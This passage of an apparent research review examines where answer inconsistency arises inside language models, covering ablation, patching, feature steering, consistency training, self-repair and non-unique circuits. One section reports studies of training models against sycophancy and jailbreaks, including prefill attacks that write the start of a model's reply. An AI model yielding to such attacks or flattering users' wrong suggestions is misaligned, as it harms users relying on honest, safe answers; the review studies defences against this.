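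Ablation supports a similar conclusion. Mean ablation of this block, using an average from lists of different words, changed the model's answer for ten apples from 14 to 11, while zero ablation left it at 14. Across six list lengths from 8 to 15, the model counted correctly at three lengths after mean ablation and at one after zero ablation. Both methods moved the scores towards the right answer at every length, so the block does contribute to the error.

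In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the MLP block at layer 14 left the answer at 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. It also changed a correct answer of 8 to 7. The paper calls the block causally responsible for the failure, but zeroing it in this model did not change the answer for the ten-word list, which the paper uses for most of its analysis.

The sample is very small. The study used one prompt for each condition and always took the most likely token, so its ten repetitions with different random seeds count as one observation. The five rewordings come from a single model. The claim that the models "know" the right count relies on probes trained on 13 lists with 3 to 15 repeated words. A longer list always means a longer prompt, so the probes may have detected the prompt's length rather than the count.

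### Attention or MLP blocks

Neither attention nor MLP blocks matter more in general. On school mathematics, ablating attention recovered slightly more in Mistral and Llama-3, and ablating MLPs recovered slightly more in Qwen, but without a baseline these differences are weak evidence. On simple recall tasks, attention heads clearly influence whether a prompt works, and the most thorough test of this used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yang, Li and colleagues did not run the same test on MLP blocks. In the counting task, late MLP blocks contribute to the wrong number in two small Llama models, but the study did not ablate attention blocks.

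Even a fair comparison would need to control for how much removing each block hurts performance in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components most important for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's components usually hurt performance on that task more than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. But removing the components chosen for another task hurt almost as much. The difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another.

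The overlap between tasks consisted largely of MLP blocks, which make up about 4% of all components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of those selected. If removing an MLP block makes a flip disappear, the block may therefore be one that the model needs for nearly everything. The selection method affected which components were selected more than the task did. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the two methods' selections for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's selections for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

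The architecture suggests that attention often carries the effect of a changed word or comma to the last token, where an MLP block can then turn the altered state into a different answer. The recall and counting studies fit this order, since the lexical task heads act before the answer appears and the MLP blocks write a number near the end. But the studies cover different tasks, and no experiment has yet followed one answer flip through both steps.

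## Steering, editing and training at the located site

If a site controls consistency, changing it should make a model's answers more stable, and an equally large change at a comparable site should not. The comparison is necessary because a change that helps at every site doesn't show which one controls consistency. Earlier attempts at repair were inconclusive. Yang, Chen and colleagues' edit of selected heads looked effective mainly because they compared it with a random edit that did harm, and Han and colleagues' best repairs fixed at most 12% of flips.

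### Steering single features

One coordinate of an activation often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it tends to have side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature then has a single meaning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LF-Steering*, used one to make Llama-2-7B-chat more consistent across paraphrases. For a state h at the chosen layer, the autoencoder computes

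z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc turns the 4,096 coordinates of h into 65,536 features. TopK keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder W_dec uses them to compute ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training on 850,000 samples of public text aimed to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

To choose the layer, the researchers trained Yang, Chen and colleagues' agreement probes on each layer's states and took the layer with the highest test accuracy. Accuracy was around 65% in the early layers and higher from layer 17 to layer 32. To choose the features, they collected 500 pairs in which the model answered one wording correctly and a paraphrase wrongly. For each feature i they computed

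g_i = average of |z_i(right) − z_i(wrong)|

and kept the features for which g_i exceeded 0.1. During a run, they added 20 · g_i to every selected feature that was already active.

As published, this formula discards the direction of the difference. A feature that is stronger when the model answers wrongly also has a positive g_i, so steering strengthens it too. The method also doesn't compare features across paraphrases that led to the same answer, so it could select a feature that responds only to wording. One selected feature responds to phrases such as "Kindly answer 'yes' or 'no'". Because every pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, the method may improve accuracy more than consistency. On questions about sport, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, while the average similarity between answers to different wordings went from 0.79 to 0.78.

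The most informative results come from yes-or-no reading questions, the only set with controls for location:

| Change to the model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 10.55 |
| Selected features at the selected layer | 66.4 | 3.39 |
| Random layer | 58.4 | 8.01 |
| Random features | 51.1 | 16.59 |
| Selected layer, without the autoencoder | 50.5 | 9.07 |
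| Selected layer, vector from one pair of prompts | 55.7 | 11.63 |
| Selected layer, average vector from many pairs | 53.9 | 9.58 |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues' edit of selected heads | 57.5 | 5.10 |

Steering at the selected layer raised accuracy by 20 points. Steering at a random layer raised it by 12 points and reduced the standard deviation by about a third as much as the selected layer did, so much of the benefit did not depend on the choice of layer. The type of edit mattered at least as much as the layer. Four edits at the same layer gave accuracies from 50.5% to 66.4%, and one of them made accuracy vary more between wordings than it did in the unedited model. Testing only that edit might have led researchers to conclude that the layer had nothing to do with consistency.

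The advantage of feature steering over the older method of editing heads also varied between tasks. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, feature steering reached 68.4% and head editing reached 68.6%, with almost equal standard deviations.

### Training internal states to match

Training can build a similar change into the weights. In *consistency training*, each example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's preference for a wrong option. The pairs test the same kind of stability as paraphrases do, though the wrapped prompt is not a paraphrase of the clean one. The older version of the method trains on outputs alone. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to give that answer to the wrapped prompt.

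Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a study from Google DeepMind, introduced a version that matches the residual stream instead. It minimizes

average over t and ℓ of ‖h_{t,ℓ}(wrapped) − h⁰_{t,ℓ}(clean)‖²

where h⁰ is the state in the model before training. The average covers every layer ℓ, but only the token positions t in the longest stretch of text with which both prompts end. This excludes the added text and the reply. Matching at all positions had made the model behave erratically.

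Activation matching and output training both made four Gemma models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. Activation matching raised the share of questions on which the models resisted the suggestion by 11 to 15 percentage points, and output training raised it by 10 to 13. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of the time, and its rate rose to 86.7% with activation matching and 89.2% with output training. Output training worked far better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. On one set of them, it cut Gemini's compliance from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation matching cut it only to 52.2%.

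Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested which layers matter by copying the clean prompt's states into Gemma 2 2B's runs on wrapped prompts. Copying at all layers raised resistance to sycophancy from 49% to 86%, while copying at layer 20 alone raised it to 65%. They conclude that enforcing consistency at every layer is better. But copying every position's state at one layer should reproduce the clean prompt's next token. If the single-layer patch covered all positions, the gap between 65% and 86% must come from misaligned tokens or from later tokens of the reply, so it doesn't show that sycophancy arises in many layers.

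In the other test, Irpan and colleagues trained only the weights in the second half of the network. Resistance rose from 48.9% to 60.0%, compared with 64.0% after training all layers. They infer that the mechanisms behind sycophancy are not confined to later layers. But training the second half alone achieved almost three-quarters of the full gain. The gain could be smaller because fewer weights were trained, and training the first half alone would have helped to check this.

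### MLP states and attention patterns

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more versions of consistency training. One matches the intermediate values inside each MLP block across the two prompts, using cosine distance. The other matches every head's attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. By default, both cover all layers and the tokens the prompts share. Both train small additions to the attention blocks and leave the MLP weights fixed.

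They also varied the layers at which the loss applied in Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the increase in the probability of choosing a wrong option when the prompt suggests it:

| Layers matched | MLP states | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.532 | 0.517 |
| All | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Last half | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Last quarter | 0.108 | below 0.001 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude from the MLP results that the circuits for sycophancy span all layers, but suggest from the attention results that the signal is concentrated in late layers. Both sets of results come from the same model and behaviour, so at least one of these conclusions must reflect the training method rather than the location of sycophancy. Training with a loss on the last quarter of layers can also change weights in earlier layers, because those weights affect the later states. No test matched only early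 layers.

Across five models, matching internal states reduced the effect of wrong suggestions much more than output training did. On held-out prompts, the average effect fell to 78% of its original size with output training, 19% with MLP matching, 4% with residual-stream matching and 2% with attention matching. Irpan and colleagues had found output training and residual-stream matching about equally effective, including on Gemma 3 4B, where Gautam and colleagues' output training had almost no effect. The training settings probably explain the conflict, since Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The gains from internal matching carried over only slightly to another sycophancy test, where the models still agreed with the user 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 90% before training and 50% for a model with no tendency to agree.

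Token position limits training on internal states more firmly than layer does. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, for example "Yes, absolutely". Prompt tokens cannot attend to later text, so their states are the same with and without the attack, and training the model to match those states corrects nothing. The attack raised compliance by 44 percentage points before training, 0 after output training, 41 after attention matching and 65 after residual-stream matching. In a summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal matching only where each affected token has a clean counterpart. Free paraphrases often do not meet this condition.

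To find where training had changed Gemma-3-4B, Gautam and colleagues copied single states from trained versions into the original model. Copying the last prompt token's state at layer 26 of 34 restored the right answer on 78% of the questions that training had fixed. This is unsurprising for a late patch at the last token, and it doesn't show where the change occurred. The three kinds of internal matching shifted the model's activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 at layer 13, while output training shifted them in an unrelated direction. But output training had left this model as sycophantic as before (0.524 compared with 0.520), so the comparison doesn't show two ways of producing the same behaviour.

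Irpan and colleagues' training curves suggest that a model can become more consistent even as its internal states move further apart. Both of their methods made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, but output training increased the distance between the clean and wrapped states. This weakens the case for using Kang and colleagues' correlations to choose a remedy, because even if distant states predict disagreement, bringing them closer is not the only way to reduce it.

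### Wrong signs in five models

The first direct test to show that locating information in a model does not necessarily reveal where to intervene came from research on weight editing, which changes a model's stored parameters, for example to replace a fact. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not predict where such edits would succeed. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) extended the test to steering in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*.

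This study examined wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product and sum of a determinant correctly but wrote one minus where a plus belonged, and so answered 323 instead of 83. Because the study never compares equivalent prompts, it provides no evidence about where inconsistency arises. However, it tests whether locating where a model determines an output makes it possible to change that output, and does so more thoroughly than any study of consistency described here.

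Agarwal and colleagues studied five models on determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set pass thresholds, and 2,253 new cases for testing. For each case, they fed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign, then used the logit lens to track the lead of the sign the model had written over the opposite sign. In 70% to 100% of the clear errors, depending on model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then used direct logit attribution to identify the late MLP blocks that contributed most to the lead.

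Some of these blocks are *amplifiers*, which support whichever sign the model is about to write. Others are *stamps*, which push towards one fixed sign, minus in every case. The difference shows on determinant errors where the model writes a plus. On these errors, layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B added 2.99 to the plus sign's lead on average, so it is an amplifier. Layer 75 of Qwen-2.5-72B reduced that lead by 0.72, so it is a stamp. Qwen can still write a plus because another block, in layer 77, pushes strongly towards plus.

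To change a wrong minus, the researchers took the direction d̂ that separates the two signs in the output matrix and altered the output o of two located blocks:

o′ = o − α(o · d̂)d̂

At α = 1, the intervention removes the block's contribution along d̂. The main test used α = 3, which turns a contribution of c into −2c. A change of the same size along a random direction changed only one of 923 signs.

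The table gives results on held-out cases, except for the late peaks, which include both batches. The three middle columns show the average change in the wrong sign's lead on determinants, in logits.

| Model | Late peaks, determinants (%) | Ablating located blocks | Ablating random blocks | Steering | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72 | −1.24 | +0.49 | −5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
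| Mistral-Small-24B | 95 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97 | −0.19 | −2.70 | −8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | −4.25 | −0.67 | −4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80 | −2.52 | −0.42 | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Phi-4 had the highest share of late peaks on determinants, and all its clear errors on integration peaked late, yet steering flipped only 4% of its signs on either task. Flip rates ranged widely, from 4% to 93%, even allowing for the imprecision of the top figure, which is based on 14 cases (95% interval about 69% to 99%).

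### Why Phi-4 hardly changed its answers

Steering Phi-4 lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 9.0 logits on average, more than in any other model. But the median lead was 17.8 logits, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as likely as the right one. A sign flips only if the reduction exceeds the lead. In Mistral, an average reduction of 1.0 logit flipped a third of the signs, partly because more than half of its determinant errors had leads below 2 logits. The flip rate therefore depends on the model's certainty as well as the site's influence.

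Whether Phi-4 was well localized depends on the measure. The logit lens placed its decisions late, but attribution spread the credit over about 15 late layers. Ablating the two located blocks reduced the lead less than ablating random ones, and ablating the 15 blocks with the most credit reduced it by only 1.34. By a causal standard, Phi-4's decision had not been located in those two blocks, so a late peak in the logit lens does not imply control.

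A late peak is also weak evidence about sign errors in particular, because four of the five models showed the same pattern on simple subtraction problems they almost always solved. Nor did ablation reliably predict the effect of steering, since it had almost no effect in Mistral, where steering flipped 34% and 70% of the signs.

Llama, the clearest amplifier, had the highest flip rate, while Qwen, the clearest stamp, had the lowest rates apart from Phi-4's. These results don't fit Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that the mechanism predicts whether steering succeeds, with stamps easier to steer than amplifiers. The mechanism is a better guide to side effects. With both batches combined, the same steering flipped 29 of 68 wrongly written plus signs in Llama but none of 104 in Qwen.

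It also damaged correct answers. In Llama, it turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants into plus signs. The located blocks evidently write the sign whether it is right or wrong, so the cause of the error may lie in earlier layers. Similarly, with paraphrases, intervening on a late block that writes the answer letter could change the answer even if the model's processing of the two wordings had diverged many layers before.

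Agarwal and colleagues recorded their targets and pass marks before scoring the held-out cases, which makes these results more credible. Of their 29 predictions, 23 passed, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist. The figures for Gemma are less secure because the paper's record of fixed targets lists layers 55 and 58, but its steering results come from layers 58 and 60.

The study also did not test an equally large push at another site. The method scales each block's contribution, so it makes only a small change at a block that contributes little. In Phi-4, the two control blocks in middle layers contributed 0.04 and 0.11 to the lead, compared with 1.67 and 1.16 for the located blocks. Scaling the control blocks was therefore almost certain to have no effect. The comparison with a random direction shows that the direction of the push matters, but it does not show that the layer matters.

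### What an intervention can show about location

A successful intervention shows that a particular edit at that site can change the model's output. This is a weak result near the end of the network, because a push along the direction that separates two answers will flip any answer whose lead is small enough. To support a claim about location, researchers would need to apply pushes of equal size at many layers, using the best available edit at each, and find a clearly larger effect in one region. To support a claim about consistency, they would also need to measure agreement between answers directly, and track how often the model gives each answer and whether correct answers stay correct.

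Successful training at the located site is even weaker evidence, because the optimizer can make any change there that lowers the loss, including one that compensates for a fault elsewhere.

A failed intervention is just as ambiguous when the only measurement is whether the answer changed. The push may have been too small to overcome the original answer's lead, the edit may have been poorly suited to the site, or later layers may have compensated. Measuring the lead distinguishes the first explanation from the other two, as it does for Phi-4. If several strong edits at a site change neither the answer nor the lead, that is good evidence that the output doesn't depend on that site alone, though the site may still make a contribution that other components can replace.

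## Why one behaviour can have several locations or none

When other components can replace what a site contributes, even a well-controlled intervention there may leave the answer unchanged.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose the right answer starts with a lead of −1, so the wrong answer is ahead, and two attention heads each add 3. The lead becomes −1 + 3 + 3 = 5, and the model answers correctly. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same and each head looks irrelevant. Removing both returns the lead to −1, and the model answers incorrectly.

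Measuring the lead instead of counting flips would reveal both heads, because removing either one lowers the lead by 3. The result also depends on whether the test removes a head's output or restores it. Suppose a rewording switches both heads off, so the model answers wrongly. Patching in either head's output from the original run raises the lead from −1 to 2 and restores the right answer. Ablating one head at a time in the original run therefore suggests that neither matters, while patching into the reworded run suggests that each alone is responsible. Both results are correct because either head is enough to produce the right answer, so neither is necessary.

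Testing heads in pairs would work for this example, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Larger groups do occur. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 sets of heads whose removal pushed a model towards a chosen impairment. In the 50 sets with more than one head, removing a single head was not enough, partly because the search stopped as soon as one head sufficed. A more informative test removed a whole set and then restored heads. With the set removed, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly. Restoring every head raised this to 8, but restoring the best single head of those tested raised it only to 5.5.

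The same cause may explain some of the diffuse results described earlier, such as the attribution of Phi-4's sign errors to about 15 late layers, or the detector that worked just as well without its 50 most heavily weighted heads.

### Self-repair

The two heads in the example do not affect each other. In a real network, later components depend on what earlier ones add, so ablating an earlier component changes what the later ones contribute. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one block's output at a time with its output from other prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 added much more to the answer's score. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together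 restored about 70% of the lost score.

When later blocks compensate for an ablated block, they distort the ablation map. Suppose a middle block directly adds 2.0 to the answer's score and a block near the output adds 1.0. If later blocks restore 70% of the loss from ablating the middle block and none of the loss from ablating the late one, the measured losses are 0.6 and 1.0. The late block then looks more important, although its direct contribution is half as large. Ablation is therefore likely to underrate the middle layers, where distances and probes most often showed signs of disagreement between equivalent prompts.

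No constant factor can correct for this. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the right token's score even rose after the ablation. Part of the repair involved no other head or MLP block. The final normalization divides the last vector by its scale, and removing a head usually makes that scale smaller, which enlarges everything that remains:

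change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · Δd

Here S and S′ are the scale before and after the ablation, and Δd is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, a drop of less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

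Normalization matters less for answer flips, because it multiplies the scores of both answers by the same factor. With a factor of 1.02, a lead of 1 grows by only 0.02. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured the difference between the scores for "true" and "false", which may be why it could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalization. Rushing and Nanda instead measured the score of one token.

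Ahmad and colleagues also challenge the idea that backup components switch on after an ablation. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of true and false statements. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict, then gradually changed the signal in those neurons. The signal strength λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons don't distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal of the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

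E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later components, and negative for 52 of them. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. The component then contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 when λ is 0. A researcher who compares only those two runs could mistake it for a backup that switched on, although its contribution depends on λ in the same way in both. Replacing an output with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt sets λ to different values, so ablation maps made with different replacements aren't directly comparable.

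All 81 components had output weights linked to words for truth or falsity, and the main experiments covered a single task, so the share of counterweights may differ for other components or tasks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, and found that the backup heads contributed more and more while the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

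Researchers can look for backups by removing the main components and then checking which others have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model must work out whether Mary or John receives something. The method identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads it selected to the known set of components roughly halved a measure of incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

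### Removing whole layers

Models can also tolerate the loss of an entire layer. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token. Changing the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) similarly reports that running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them.

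Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections make this possible. Each layer adds to a running sum, so removing one leaves the others with most of their usual input. Neighbouring layers also seem to compensate for each other. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of skipping eight layers in LLaDA-8B, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. The model kept 94% of its accuracy on school mathematics if no two skipped layers were adjacent, but only 40% if adjacent layers could be skipped. Deleting one layer at a time can therefore make a whole region look unimportant.

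Which layers seem redundant depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing one layer of Qwen3-8B to delete. Layer 7 seemed most redundant based on the similarity of internal states, but deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Layer 17 seemed most redundant based on how little the output changed when two layers swapped places, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

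The type of answer matters even more. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on general knowledge. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of given options. When the models had to write out an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also did substantial damage. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B was especially sensitive to losing layers 6, 23 and 35, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

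Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found similar sharp drops in mathematics and programming performance when they removed a single layer. The layers that caused these drops were at different depths in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Summarization was mostly unaffected. To check whether the models were just losing track during long replies, the researchers asked them for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of the Llama model still caused many errors, so the removal impaired the arithmetic itself.

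Multiple-choice tests can hide the damage done by removing parts of a model, because they compare only the listed options. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions on which such a model could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produce it unaided. On these questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. For a study of consistency, failing to produce the right answer unaided counts as a changed answer.

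### Several circuits that pass the same test

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the network is removed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every candidate circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then assigned logical operations such as AND and OR to the neurons in each of these circuits. On average, 536 assignments fitted each circuit's activations.

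It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to four. Language models are far larger and also perform far more tasks, so the first trend suggests more explanations and the second suggests fewer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in real models, several groups of neurons could each be sufficient for the same answer. Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. This makes answer flips harder to locate, because they are most likely when two answers are nearly tied.

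Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation can be useful without being unique when the goal is to predict or control a model. But such an explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know which components the model relies on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a pathway can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Preferring the smallest circuit also did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

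When two circuits reproduce the same behaviour, how much this matters for location depends on how much they differ. Circuits that differ in only a few heads within the same layers still lie in the same region. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the case where two circuits reproduce the behaviour but have few connections in common. Circuits with almost no overlap may lie in different regions.

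### A direction that creates the effect it seems to reveal

Patching a single direction within a component's activation can fail in a subtler way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose the recipient run has input 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and the donor run has input 5, so h = (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives h₁ + h₂ its donor value of 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1. The result is h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output even though the patch didn't change h₃.

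They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model read that Mary and John had gone to a store and that John had then given away some milk. It had to name Mary as the recipient. They patched in activations from a sentence with the first two names in the opposite order. Patching one trained direction in the MLP block of layer 8 reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. If the block carried this information, patching all of it should have had at least as much effect, but that raised the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after a similar correction. It reduced the lead by 140.7% before the correction, which on average put the wrong name ahead, and by 127.5% afterward.

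In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the observed cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the three-unit network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, if patching a direction changes the output but patching its whole component does not, that is poor evidence that the component normally causes the difference between two prompts.

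### Circuits that change with the prompts

Most methods for finding circuits score each connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that the scores vary between inputs even when they are computed exactly, which was feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. Because of the cutoff, small differences in the average scores can change which connections are included in a circuit. With a cutoff of 0.50, a connection that scores 0.51 on one sample of prompts and 0.49 on another is included in only the first circuit.

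*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits found with EAP-IG, a common approximate method, change markedly when the prompts that define a behaviour are paraphrased. Some of this variation comes from the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and found more similar circuits across them with a modified method. But different sentence templates still activated distinct circuits, so some of the variation seems to reflect real differences in how the model processes the prompts. A study of answer flips needs to preserve those differences.

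The circuit a researcher finds also depends on choices such as the metric, the type of ablation and the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied these choices for one model and one task. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they contain information about the model, but a single circuit is an unreliable guide to which components matter.

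Different circuits might still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this by citing a study of Pythia models in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* rejects this reading of its own results because its circuits behaved almost independently (a kappa of 0.01, where 0 is agreement by chance). Even if the mechanism is the same, different circuits still give researchers different answers about which heads to monitor or edit.

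### Averages over prompts and models

Most maps of layers are averages, and an average can peak at a layer that decides none of the answers. Suppose that patching has these effects on two prompts, and that an answer changes only if the effect exceeds 0.6:

| Layer | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The average is highest at layer 15, where patching changes neither answer. Effects can also cancel out. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's lead on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0.

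*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that one circuit for a mixture of tasks could combine two mechanisms and still reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as separate circuits did. Even variants of a single task produced circuits that overlapped little and often worked poorly on each other's prompts. The study therefore groups prompts that the model processes similarly before looking for a circuit. A simple first step for research on answer flips would be to draw separate maps for changes of wording, format and names, and to report how often each layer is the best one for an individual pair of prompts.

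Averaging across models also requires aligning their layers, because the same stage of processing can fall at different relative depths. Lad and colleagues propose that models go through four stages, from combining neighbouring tokens to sharpening the final prediction, and that the shift towards predicting specific words begins about halfway through. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy. In Rana's study, the answer was readable at a relative depth of 0.6 in the Llama model but not yet in the Qwen one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) places boundaries in Qwen3-8B at layers 6 and 25 of 36, or relative depths of 0.17 and 0.69, based on which layers can be skipped or repeated with little harm to performance. Aligning models by a shared event, such as the layer where the answer first becomes readable, would make their maps easier to compare.

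### What partial localization can still do

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in their measured effects rarely changes which ones stand out. If one head has ten times the effect of the next, and later layers make up for 70% of that effect when it is ablated, it still appears three times as important. Components near the cutoff are most likely to be misclassified.

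Some behaviours are fairly concentrated. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues traced 52.7% of the total effect on true-or-false verdicts to a single neuron. They fitted straight lines to the contributions of later components at three signal strengths, and these lines predicted the contributions at two new strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Predicting new measurements is a much stronger test than finding where an effect peaks. However, almost half of the effect lies outside that neuron, and the study provides little evidence about questions on which the model is unsure.

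Controls also make more modest claims credible. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed a probe's direction at each layer of two small models and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. In the early layers, removing random directions could do just as much damage. On a bracket-matching task, the probes were most accurate at the last layer, where removing their direction had almost no effect. If removing the chosen direction at a layer does several times more damage than removing random ones, on prompts not used to choose that direction, then the layer does affect the behaviour, even if other layers could replace it.

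One site that works reliably on new prompts may be enough for monitoring or steering, even if others work equally well. An explanation of an answer flip must also account for the backup sites that can take over when that one is disabled. Neighbouring layers often compensate for each other's removal, so ablating a short range of layers may reveal a dependence that single-layer tests miss. Removing more of the network also does more general damage, so the results should be compared with those from ablating other ranges of the same length, and from the same ablation on pairs of prompts whose answers agree.
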